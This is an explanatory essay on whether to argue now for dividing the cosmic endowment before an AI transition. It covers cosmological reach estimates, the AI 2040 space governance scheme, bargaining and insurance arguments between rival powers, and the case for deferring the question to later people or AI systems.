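# Should we advocate dividing the cosmic endowment before the AI transition?

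## What does it mean to advocate dividing the cosmic endowment now?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost none of it has an owner. Some writers on the long-term future want people to start arguing now about how to share it, because they expect an AI transition, in which AI comes to do most of the work and research that humans do now and then surpasses them. They fear that whoever has the best machines at the end of the transition will take what lies beyond Earth. Others answer that the question can wait, or that raising it early does harm.

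A division is any rule that gives different parties or value systems control over separate parts of the endowment. A value system is a view of what is worth bringing about, which a person, group, state or AI can hold. Under a fixed rule, such as equal shares per person, no party can increase its share by gaining wealth or strength first. Each party's share under a bargaining-power rule depends on its wealth or strength at the time of the bargain. Many people who favour a division care less about the exact rule than about resource pluralism, the aim that many value systems should control substantial resources in the long run.

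Early advocacy means arguing for a division before the transition, through research, publication, lobbying or a binding commitment. The alternative is to defer the question until later people or AI systems can answer it better.

### How much there is to divide

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach for good. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out where the limit lies. He uses comoving distance, a measure that factors the expansion out: picture a grid that stretches along with space, on which the galaxies stay roughly put. On that grid a ray of light makes less headway every year, and the total distance it can ever cover is finite. For light that set off at the Big Bang, the total comes to 62.9 billion light years. In the 13.8 billion years since then, light has covered 46.4 billion of them, which is the radius of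 the universe that astronomers can observe. What remains is the most that anything leaving Earth today could cover:

62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

Ord calls the sphere with this radius the affectable universe. No ship or signal that leaves now can ever get beyond it. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the sphere takes up (16.5 / 46.4)³ of the observable universe, or about 4.5 per cent, and contains a similar share of the galaxies.

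That still leaves about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars. About eight billion people are alive today, so equal shares would give each person two and a half galaxies, or about 125 billion stars.

These figures assume travel at the speed of light, which no ship will quite reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) calculates how many galaxies slower probes could reach. The last column below divides today's population by those counts.

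| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest reach, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach | Living people per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | about 70 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | about 10 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | about 2 |

Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and at their density Ord's sphere would hold seven or eight billion of them rather than 20 billion. The size of an equal share is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three before accounting for probe speed. But even with the slowest probes, one person's share would be billions of stars, since a galaxy like the Milky Way has about 250 billion.

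The endowment is shrinking slowly. Each year the radius of the affectable universe falls by about one light year, and about three galaxies become unreachable. A sphere of radius r light years that shrinks by one light year loses about 3/r of its volume, which here is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion and argues that this relative loss is what matters, so the receding galaxies are a poor reason for haste. At that rate, a thousand-year delay would lose about one five-millionth of the endowment, which means any urgency has to come from events on Earth.

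All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that the model has strong experimental support but that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, the boundaries will need to be redrawn.

### Why the transition might open space

The expectation that people will settle space soon depends on a forecast about economic growth and a claim about engineering.

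*The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once AI systems can do research, the effect might be like having 25 times as many researchers each year, with each researcher also getting smarter. The world could then see a century of growth in a decade or less. On this argument, anyone who thought it plausible that humans would develop space this century should find it plausible within two decades.

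When such growth would begin depends on AI, and the estimated timelines are short. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from a group of AI forecasters, predicts that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a guide to the scenario by Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes double- and even triple-digit yearly growth during the 2030s.

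Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet, turn its metal and rock into mirrors and put the mirrors into orbit around the sun. The mirrors send energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Processing a batch of material takes five years, but each round has far more power than the last, so the growth is exponential. The machines use up Mercury in a little over 31 years, most of it in the last four. The finished swarm of mirrors captures a large part of the sun's output, and about six hours of its power would launch two fusion-powered probes, travelling at 80 per cent of light speed, to every galaxy they could reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that builds copies of itself on arrival.

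The timing is much less well supported than the physics. Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physical law permits, and they admit that estimating when anyone could build such machines is far harder. They treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible over the next few millennia. The six-hour figure also depends on a tiny payload. With a 500-ton replicator, their upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power. Their paper implies settlement within decades only when combined with a forecast of very fast AI progress. A reader who rejects that forecast can accept every equation and still expect settlement to be a thousand years away.

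If the forecast is right, the order of events matters. The Effective Altruism Forum essay predicts that whoever reaches space first will gain control of vast resources, and it warns of a serious risk of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. *How to make the future better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could begin with a space grab, which means taking unowned resources in space before there is any agreement on who may have them. The solar system alone might offer a billionfold increase in energy. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use that energy to make its lead permanent without leaving the solar system.

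### Research, proposals, lobbying and commitments

People who argue about early advocacy often have different activities in mind. Four of them need separating.

Private research is the least conspicuous approach. Specialists work out which rules are possible and what each would lead to, without pressing any of them on the public. Talks at small expert workshops are close to this, such as Vollmer's *Post AGI Space Governance* (2024), given at a workshop on space futures. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) Carson Ezell, who has worked on space governance, conceded in a forum exchange that concrete regulations from before AGI may well not matter much. He still thought the research was worth doing, because he expected some parts of the framework to last and wanted to find forms of coordination that would still work between much more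 powerful actors. He also suggested that space could serve as a testing ground for ways of governing AI.

A public proposal sets out a particular scheme for anyone to read. *AI 2040* contains one. Another is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes a system for policing settled space. Publishing a scheme is valuable largely because it lets others criticize it, but the writers can no longer choose their readers, and investors, officials and rival governments can draw their own lessons from it.

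Lobbying asks particular officials to do a particular thing, which uses up their patience and the lobbyist's standing with them. A lobbyist can ask for something other than a division. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends both delaying decisions about space governance and improving them. These recommendations are compatible, because an adviser can study good rules for years while asking governments not to adopt any yet.

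Binding commitments are treaties, laws, contracts and anything else meant to hold the parties to their word later. The main one in force, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other part of outer space. A government can also announce a position without binding anybody. On election night in November 2026, President Trump proclaimed America's right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, as Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*. The proclamation came with no new programmes, but it counts against the idea that officials will leave the subject alone if theorists keep quiet about it.

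An objection to one of these activities may not apply to the others. If talk of galaxies makes an adviser look foolish to a minister, that is a reason against lobbying, but hardly a reason against writing a research paper that no minister will read. The worry that people today will choose badly and bind their descendants applies fully to treaties, but much less to a proposal that anyone may improve on next year. All four activities take time and talent, though a handful of researchers uses less of both than a campaign. The activities do overlap, because government staff read published research. Even so, anyone who objects that it is too early still has to specify which activity they mean.

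### The scheme in *AI 2040*

The fullest published proposal is in the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A* and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors present the scenario as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and regulate AI together. They pause AI development for some years once systems are about as able as the best human experts, and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened.

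In the scenario, aligned superintelligence, which reliably acts as its legitimate principals intend, exists by 2040. These systems then work with human governments on humanity's future in space, including how to divide the galaxies. The division is therefore set after the transition, and only the scheme's publication comes before it. This is a modest form of early advocacy because nobody has to give up a claim to a galaxy in 2026.

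Commentators on the epilogue and the supplement report that everyone would receive a claim on resources in space, which they could trade, including for assets on Earth. Someone with no interest in distant galaxies could sell their claim and live very well on Earth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the material even covers the type of auction that should determine who gets how many galaxies. Owners would have wide freedom within their own territory, but universal rights would still apply, including prohibitions on slavery and torture.

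Three further ideas qualify this market. The supplement suggests a waiting period before people may sell, while conceding that even this is somewhat paternalistic. Such a rule would help because few people would know what a galaxy is worth in the first months. The supplement also suggests releasing the resources in tranches, with 10 per cent at the start, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium, and so on. On Ord's figures, the first tranche would hold about two billion galaxies, one for every four people alive. Holding the rest back would lose very little, because a thousand years of expansion removes only about three thousand of the 20 billion galaxies. The third idea is to set aside 10 per cent for people who acted altruistically.

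The scheme mixes a fixed rule with a bargaining-power rule. Giving every person a claim is close to a fixed rule, since nobody gets a larger initial claim by being rich. But claims can be sold freely, so a person who enters the transition with large holdings on Earth can buy other people's galaxies. The epilogue accepts that the wealthy may end up controlling much of space, a result that has drawn criticism. The waiting period and the tranches would slow this but not stop it. How far the scheme serves resource pluralism therefore depends on how many people keep their claims.

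Property in space also needs someone to enforce it, and distance makes that hard. If one settlement conquers a neighbouring galaxy, the news may take millions of years to reach anybody able to respond. In a passage Forethought quotes, the supplement suggests that every probe bound for another star system might carry a "nightwatchman ASI", a superintelligent guard that would stop the new colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others. Forethought takes up the idea and widens the guard's duties to include preventing colonies from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Its essay calls the arrangement a lock-in event, and the writers would probably oppose it if nobody can guarantee that the guard keeps to a narrow code.

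The AI Futures Project is not firmly committed to its scheme. Its website lists the Space Governance Plan under "Speculative Analysis", and the team left the subject out of the main text, partly because it worried about how readers in Washington would react. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one author said that they wanted to sketch concrete solutions and so did not stop at a handover to AI systems, but that in practice humans should mostly be handing over at that stage. The most detailed published plan for dividing the endowment therefore comes from people who at least partly favour deferral.

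### The case and the objections

Supporters of early advocacy hold that a lead in AI could let one party seize the endowment for good. They also hold that people will agree on fair shares more readily now than once the winners know who they are. In their view, people now are behind something like a veil of ignorance, where they agree on rules before knowing which position they will occupy under them.

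Those who prefer deferral reply that later people or AI systems will understand the question better, so dividing the endowment now risks locking in a mistake. Others doubt that any such agreement would hold, and *On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that today's property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence to a lack of imagination. A third group would rather spend the effort on preventing existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which would leave little to share. Some advisers fear that officials who hear about owning galaxies will ignore the rest of what they are told. A proposal that lets wealth or strength decide the shares may also lead its readers to start grabbing what they can.

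## Why might shares be easier to settle before the AI transition than after it?

People usually share with a rival because the rival can hurt them or has something they want. A state or company that gets far enough ahead in AI might lose both reasons within a few years. Much of the case for settling shares early rests on this worry, though parts of it would hold even if nobody got that far ahead.

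### How a lead in AI could become a lead in space

Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. By these figures, the sun emits about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now produces.

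The two writers, both at Forethought, describe how a lead in software could turn into control of that energy. AI systems first speed up research. They then help design robots that can replace factory workers, so the supply of human labour no longer limits how fast industry can grow. Robots build factories that build more robots, and output doubles every few years or even every few months. Some of this machinery goes to the asteroids or the Moon, where materials that are scarce on Earth are plentiful.

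How much a head start is worth depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with output doubling every d years, and one starts L years before the other. The leader stays ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, and a one-year head start makes it 3 per cent larger than an otherwise identical economy. If output doubles every three months, the same head start makes it 16 times larger. Two such countries mining the same asteroids in proportion to their output, until none were left, would end up with about 94 and 6 per cent of them. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens further.

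The leader could claim the asteroids without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's expansion. Russia was a modest power in the mid-1500s, but better weapons helped it expand its territory fiftyfold by 1900, and it still owes much of its strength to that land. Unlike Siberia, the asteroids have no inhabitants who could resist. The balance of power could shift against a rival without the rival losing anything it could demand back. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clear rule would help, because other countries would be more willing to stop an exclusive grab, while they still could, if it plainly broke international law.

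The advantage could become permanent beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could expect to keep it.

Once settlers have spread across many galaxies, renegotiating shares could take millions of years. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across that includes our own. Delegates from the edge, travelling as radio signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and their home galaxies would wait another 55 million to learn the result. He concludes that factions could divide the reachable universe most easily before the first self-copying probes leave. They could divide it by region, or they could agree that every probe will carry the same cargo, so that nobody would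 gain by settling more than their share. Either way, the settlers would have to keep the same goals for billions of years, which he expects to be very hard to arrange. His deadline is the departure of the probes, which could come long after the AI transition.

The closing-window argument therefore rests mainly on what happens within the solar system, where it depends heavily on how fast output grows. If output doubled every five years, a miner with a one-year lead would produce only 15 per cent more than its rival, and the two miners would finish with about 53 and 47 per cent of the asteroids. Rivals can also copy the leader's methods, which shortens the lead.

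The contest may also end before anyone leaves Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts would raise energy use a hundredfold, so one country has plenty of room to outgrow the others on Earth. If it did, a treaty about asteroids would come too late, and countries would have needed to bargain beforehand over control of the AI systems instead.

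### Insurance between rivals

Rivals who might each lose everything have a selfish reason to agree on shares, just as a homeowner has a reason to insure a house against lightning. No insurer will sell that policy after lightning has struck the house. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* applies the comparison to AI and concludes that people make such deals "early, or never".

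The longer paper behind that essay, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), works through a case with the United States and China. Each now controls 10 units of resources. If one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other cannot resist, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they control (logarithmic utility), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each side values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed

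10,000^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 100 units

The agreement offers fifty times that.

As one side pulls ahead, it needs a larger guaranteed share to settle. A side with probability p of winning should accept any guaranteed holding above 10,000^p units. An even split therefore suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance. Beyond that, some uneven split would still leave both better off, but they have less to gain from it. At even odds, the two minimum demands add up to 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to share out. When one side has a 90 per cent chance, the demands come to nearly 4,000 and leave about 6,000. News that moves the odds from even to nine to one thus removes more than a third of the gain, whichever side it favours. The paper therefore counts waiting to learn more as a disadvantage.

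Real rivals already have some idea who will win, so the veil of ignorance is thin. *How to make the future better* assumes that the United States currently has an advantage over China in AI. If American officials put their chance of winning at 95 per cent, they would refuse an even split, but on the paper's figures they should still prefer a guaranteed 63 per cent to the gamble. Even at 99 per cent, they should accept a guaranteed 91 per cent. With these preferences, a 1 per cent chance of losing is enough to justify leaving China the equivalent of about 1.8 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

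Disagreement about the odds is a bigger obstacle to a deal. The calculation assumes that both sides accept the same probability. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance, each would demand 63 per cent, and they could not agree. Tomasik suggests that such disagreements are one reason animals and people fight over things they could split, and adds that each side may gain by misleading the other about its strength. Early talks help only if they happen before both governments become convinced that they are winning.

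Front-runners may also face more uncertainty than their lead suggests, which gives them more reason to insure against losing out. A government whose country wins the race could lose power to a domestic company or to a faction that controls the military's AI. A shareholder in a leading AI company does not know whether a competitor will overtake it, whether the state will nationalise it, or whether its stock will be worth anything once machines do all the work.

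Yet the same shareholder can already tell which rules would favour the rich. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to letting wealth from before the transition turn into permanent rights over cosmic resources, and someone with a large stake in an AI company knows today that they would gain from allowing it. The veil of ignorance is therefore mostly gone for the choice between carrying existing wealth forward and giving everyone an equal share.

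Nearly four-fifths of humanity live outside the United States and China, and most of their governments already know that they will not win a race to superintelligence. The insurance argument gives the contenders no reason to include these countries, because they have no chance of winning to give up in exchange for a share. The two powers could insure each other by splitting the endowment between themselves. Anyone who wants shares for everybody needs a further argument from fairness, or some other source of leverage. *How to make the future better* gives the example of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which hold essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain and would have substantial bargaining power early in the transition.

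Companies can make promises of the same kind. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signs the clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extraordinary level, measured against the output of the whole world economy. The promise costs least while success looks unlikely. If the company would owe a trillion dollars on succeeding, signing has an expected cost of a billion dollars when its chance of success is one in a thousand, and 500 billion when its chance is one in two. However, the clause covers only profits, and a company that took over the asteroid belt without selling any of it might have little profit to report.

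Individuals could insure each other against uncertainty about total wealth. In an example from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Annie and Bob do not know whether governments will one day auction titles to stars or permits to capture sunlight. Bob, who is more cautious, promises Annie some of his gains if the auctions happen, and she guarantees him a minimum if they do not. Both prefer this to having no agreement, and neither needs to be ahead of the other. Such contracts would move cosmic resources from people who would be content with a secure life to people who want large amounts of them.

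Some proposals would share advanced AI instead of dividing the cosmic endowment itself. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, proposes a joint US–Chinese laboratory that would train one base model and adapt it into a version for each country. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies. This would keep both countries strong enough to bargain later, without requiring them to allocate galaxies now. In an online discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one commenter went further and suggested that the two governments build a single superintelligence aligned to "the good", but conceded that this is very far from anything now politically acceptable.

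### What cannot wait for superintelligence

Someone who expects aligned superintelligence might still want to leave the whole question to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for many problems. For example, AI will soon far outdo a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. They give seven reasons why other problems should not wait. The last column of the table applies each reason to dividing the cosmic endowment.

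| Reason not to wait | MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | What it means for a division |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI can solve it | People use moderately capable AI to seize a country or company | Whoever controls the later superintelligence is unlikely to ask it to share |
| Early decisions set precedents | Today's norms on autonomous weapons affect tomorrow's drone armies | Rules on mining asteroids may carry over to the stars |
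| Institutions and people adapt slowly | Treaties, training and terms of office all take years | Negotiators must know the subject before a crisis |
| Some deals require doubt about who will win | The United States and China promise to share | Rivals stop wanting insurance once one has won |
| Early work can bring AI help forward | Researchers gather data and frame questions, and officials cut procurement rules | AI could advise on shares before anyone grabs them |
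| Early work can improve the advice | Developers decide whether AI flatters its users or challenges them | An adviser could encourage a leader to share or to grab |
| Early work can widen access to advice | Many people get superintelligent advice, or only a few leaders do | Weaker parties could bargain with equally good advisers |

MacAskill and Moorhouse list space governance among the problems for which some opportunities to act will pass before superintelligence can help. But their reasons support preparation more strongly than they support a division. The last three concern using superintelligence well once it exists, which suits people who would rather decide later. They also sometimes recommend postponing problems that would arrive too early, for instance through an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for the time being.

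Time lags matter because AI would not speed everything up equally. Technology could advance much faster while people still think and hold elections at the usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years replayed at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that rate, fifty years' worth of new technology would arrive during a five-year treaty negotiation. AI advisers could produce a good draft in an afternoon, but ministers would still have to understand it, trust it and win support for it at home.

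According to *How to make the future better*, the parties who matter do not seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion into space, presumably because they think it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they had to negotiate these rules later, they would be starting from nothing. A small group of specialists could then save them a lot of time, even if governments adopt none of the group's proposals now.

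The argument from precedent is more immediate. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also expect governments to settle rights over asteroid mining soon. *How to make the future better* describes the current US position as very permissive towards private companies that extract space resources. If nobody argues for an alternative, that position could become the starting point for much larger claims.

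The essay suggests that a new law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Hardly anyone has a commercial interest in other stars yet, so the clause might meet little resistance. The clause would not allocate shares, but it would deny the first arrival an easy legal title. Public discussion could also set defaults for later negotiators, who often turn to whatever proposal is already familiar. A dominant power might still ignore both the clause and the defaults.

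### When a sure share beats a gamble

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that having 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than having an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. MacAskill repeats the comparison in *How to make the future better*.

Whether it holds depends on how much a party values each extra galaxy. A party with linear values gets twice as much out of twice as many galaxies. If the whole endowment counts as 1, this party values the sure share at 0.8 and the gamble at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it has no reason to prefer either. If a party's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its share, the sure share is worth √0.8, or about 0.894, while the gamble is still worth 0.8 × √1 = 0.8, so that party should take the deal.

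A destructive or risky contest would change the linear party's mind. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the endowment, or carried a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, the gamble would be worth only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the whole, and any guaranteed share above 72 per cent would be better. A plain split therefore appeals to a contender only if extra resources matter less and less to it, or if the contest is wasteful or dangerous.

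The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that a leader should accept instead of the gamble, if the contest itself uses up or destroys nothing. The logarithmic column uses the same stakes as the example with the United States and China. In the other columns, the loser gets nothing.

| Leader's chance of winning | Linear values | Square-root values | Logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1% |
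| 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |

A leader with square-root utility and a 95 per cent chance of winning would give up only a tenth of the endowment. It also takes less overconfidence to prevent a deal than under logarithmic utility. If two rivals with square-root utility each thought they had a 75 per cent chance, each would demand 56 per cent, which is more than there is to divide. Forethought's optimistic figures for the two great powers depend heavily on assuming logarithmic utility, and nobody has measured how governments value galaxies.

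Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave an optimistic version of the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. He argued that when the total grows enormously, an agreement can make every party far richer, and fighting over proportions becomes a poor use of effort. Suppose two parties hold one unit each and value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If the total grows a billionfold, to two billion, an equal split raises each party's holding by nine orders of magnitude, while taking everything would raise the winner's by 9.3. If failure would leave a party with its original one unit, it should try to take everything only if it is at least about 97 per cent sure of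 success.

But a party that would be nearly as happy with half as with everything would also be fairly happy with very little. One per cent of the two billion units is still a gain of more than seven orders of magnitude. Drexler's reasoning therefore gives everyone a reason to accept some agreement, but it gives weak parties little reason to refuse a bad one. It also fails for anyone who cares mainly about being ahead. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. A defence ministry has a more serious reason to want more than its rivals. A larger total does not reduce the conflict between such parties over their shares.

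Preferences may also change during the transition, which is another reason to bargain early. Most people's wants are now fairly easy to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if people bargained today, many could get most of what they want from goods that quickly lose their appeal as they get more of them. Once those people are very rich, they will have plenty of such goods, and their remaining wants may be linear, meaning that each extra galaxy would please them as much as the last. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts the same shift, and adds that people with easily satisfied wants may trade most of their resources to people with linear ones. On this view, a small guaranteed share would satisfy many people now, but the sure-share argument gets weaker as everyone gets richer.

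*Convergence and Compromise* also gives a reason to wait. Superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad and find deals that no human negotiator would notice. People who bargain before the transition may therefore demand less, but be less able to find good deals and enforce them.

Parties who want different things can gain from a deal even if they are not risk-averse. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of controlling the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each side. The ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the ecologists would hardly miss, and leave the ecologists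 with about 60 per cent of what they wanted. Each side then gets about 60 for certain.

On a cosmic scale the gain could be much larger. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a bargain in which people with ordinary moral views keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, settle all the other galaxies. Both groups would get close to the best future they could hope for. The prospects are worse when every party has linear values and needs the same resources for incompatible ends. *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that compromise between two such parties would give each at most about twice what it would have had alone, even if they found a way to use each galaxy that was almost perfect for both.

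With more parties, cooperation can produce a large gain even when values are linear. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can use it for copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or for something everyone values a little, such as flourishing new civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, each person makes copies and gets 1,000 units of value. If all of them switch to the shared good, each gets a million.

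By the same numbers, a one-in-a-million chance of owning every galaxy has an expected value of 1,000, since the winner would fill a million galaxies with copies. A guaranteed galaxy in a cooperative society is worth a thousand times as much. So even people with linear values should prefer a wide division, provided that they share some aim and can prevent free-riding. Forethought finds that preventing it is surprisingly hard without a government that can tax.

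Some parties should still refuse to settle. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent should prefer an even chance of using all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half of it, because the gamble is worth half of the maximum to the agent and the guaranteed half is worth only a quarter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

A more common reason to hold out is that a side expects to grow stronger. In Tomasik's account, each side's share of a compromise depends on its chance of winning, so small movements get small shares. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, and he doesn't want it to compromise early for too little. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and concedes that holding out can also go wrong. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010,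 and by 2012 its market value was below that.

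## Why not leave the division to wiser people or AI systems later?

Rivals who bargain early can reach a deal that suits them both but still divides the galaxies badly, because they don't know what galaxies are good for or who else should have one. People in a few centuries may know, and they may have AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any philosopher now alive. A thousand years of delay would put only a tiny fraction of the galaxies out of reach, so the obvious advice is to wait.

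### The case for waiting

Anyone who draws up a division today has to take a position on unsettled moral questions. *How to make the future better* lists several. Do future generations, past generations or digital people get a share? What about people who don't care about owning a distant star? May owners create beings that suffer terribly? How many star systems should remain as nature reserves, and how much should humanity govern collectively? William MacAskill, who wrote the essay, says he has no good answers.

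The arrival of digital people could be enough to make a reasonable rule go badly wrong. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can reproduce much faster than humans and live in many more places. If he is right, equal shares for the eight billion people now alive would leave almost everyone who ever lives dependent on what a few early owners chose to give them. Giving every digital being a share would also create problems. One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objected that people would clone themselves to collect more. The post's writer replied that the law could treat all clones of a person as one owner. But then a clone who had lived separately for a thousand years would have no share of their own.

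In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first cut the risk of existential catastrophe drastically, then hold a "long reflection" on what is of value, and only afterwards set about realising its potential. He suggests centuries or more for the reflection. Others have suggested tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once mentioned a million. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, includes the question of whether such a period should come before any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars. On Ord's figures, even a million years of reflection would lose less than 0.02% of the endowment.

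Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied a similar idea to AI developers in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He argued that a small group might have to act to prevent a catastrophe, but that it should do so without locking in its own moral opinions or those of any company or nation. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to lock in their moral opinions.

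The *AI 2040* author who favoured mostly handing over to AI systems argued that they might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the problems, and that using them to do so is basically the right move. In Astral Codex Ten's account, superintelligences settle whichever philosophical questions have answers, and predict whatever they can, before they help anyone plan for space. On this view, a detailed division written in 2026, including the team's own, is an illustration that better minds will replace.

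The danger is that nobody later replaces a division proposed now. MacAskill hopes that public discussion now will set defaults for later negotiators, but the same discussion would also spread a bad default. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* warns that arguments lose their qualifiers as people repeat them. "A permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in it is rich by today's standards" could reach a minister as "a permanent underclass is acceptable".

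Another argument for waiting is simpler and doesn't depend on moral philosophy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview about AI risk, Hanson, an economist, argued that people will know more about a problem later, so anyone who wants to spend heavily on it now needs a compelling reason.

All of this assumes that later people or machines will be wiser. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans have no workable moral framework, because the main ethical theories all have serious problems. It adds that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and misjudge how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and may fail. People who can't tell good moral philosophy from bad would also have trouble noticing whether their AI adviser can. The *AI 2040* writer who favours handing over conceded that AI systems this competent may be very difficult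 to make and may not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

### What *AI 2040* may have got wrong

Criticism of the scheme in *AI 2040* is the best evidence for deferring the division, because it shows how many mistakes a careful team can make or risk making in one short proposal.

The AI 2040 epilogue gives everyone a claim on space and lets them sell it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The post argues that inequality in space would be in lifespans rather than mansions. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so minds that run on them could last about a thousand times as long. Someone who sold most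 of their claim in the first years would still live for an extremely long time but die much sooner than the buyer.

How far ownership could concentrate depends on the price. According to a rough estimate in another online discussion, if all 20 billion reachable galaxies were together worth as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. The same estimate puts the lowest plausible price at about $250, because a later government would reverse a much cheaper sale as unfair. A person with $500 billion could buy 0.1% of the galaxies at $25,000 each, or 10% at $250, provided that their own purchases didn't push up the price.

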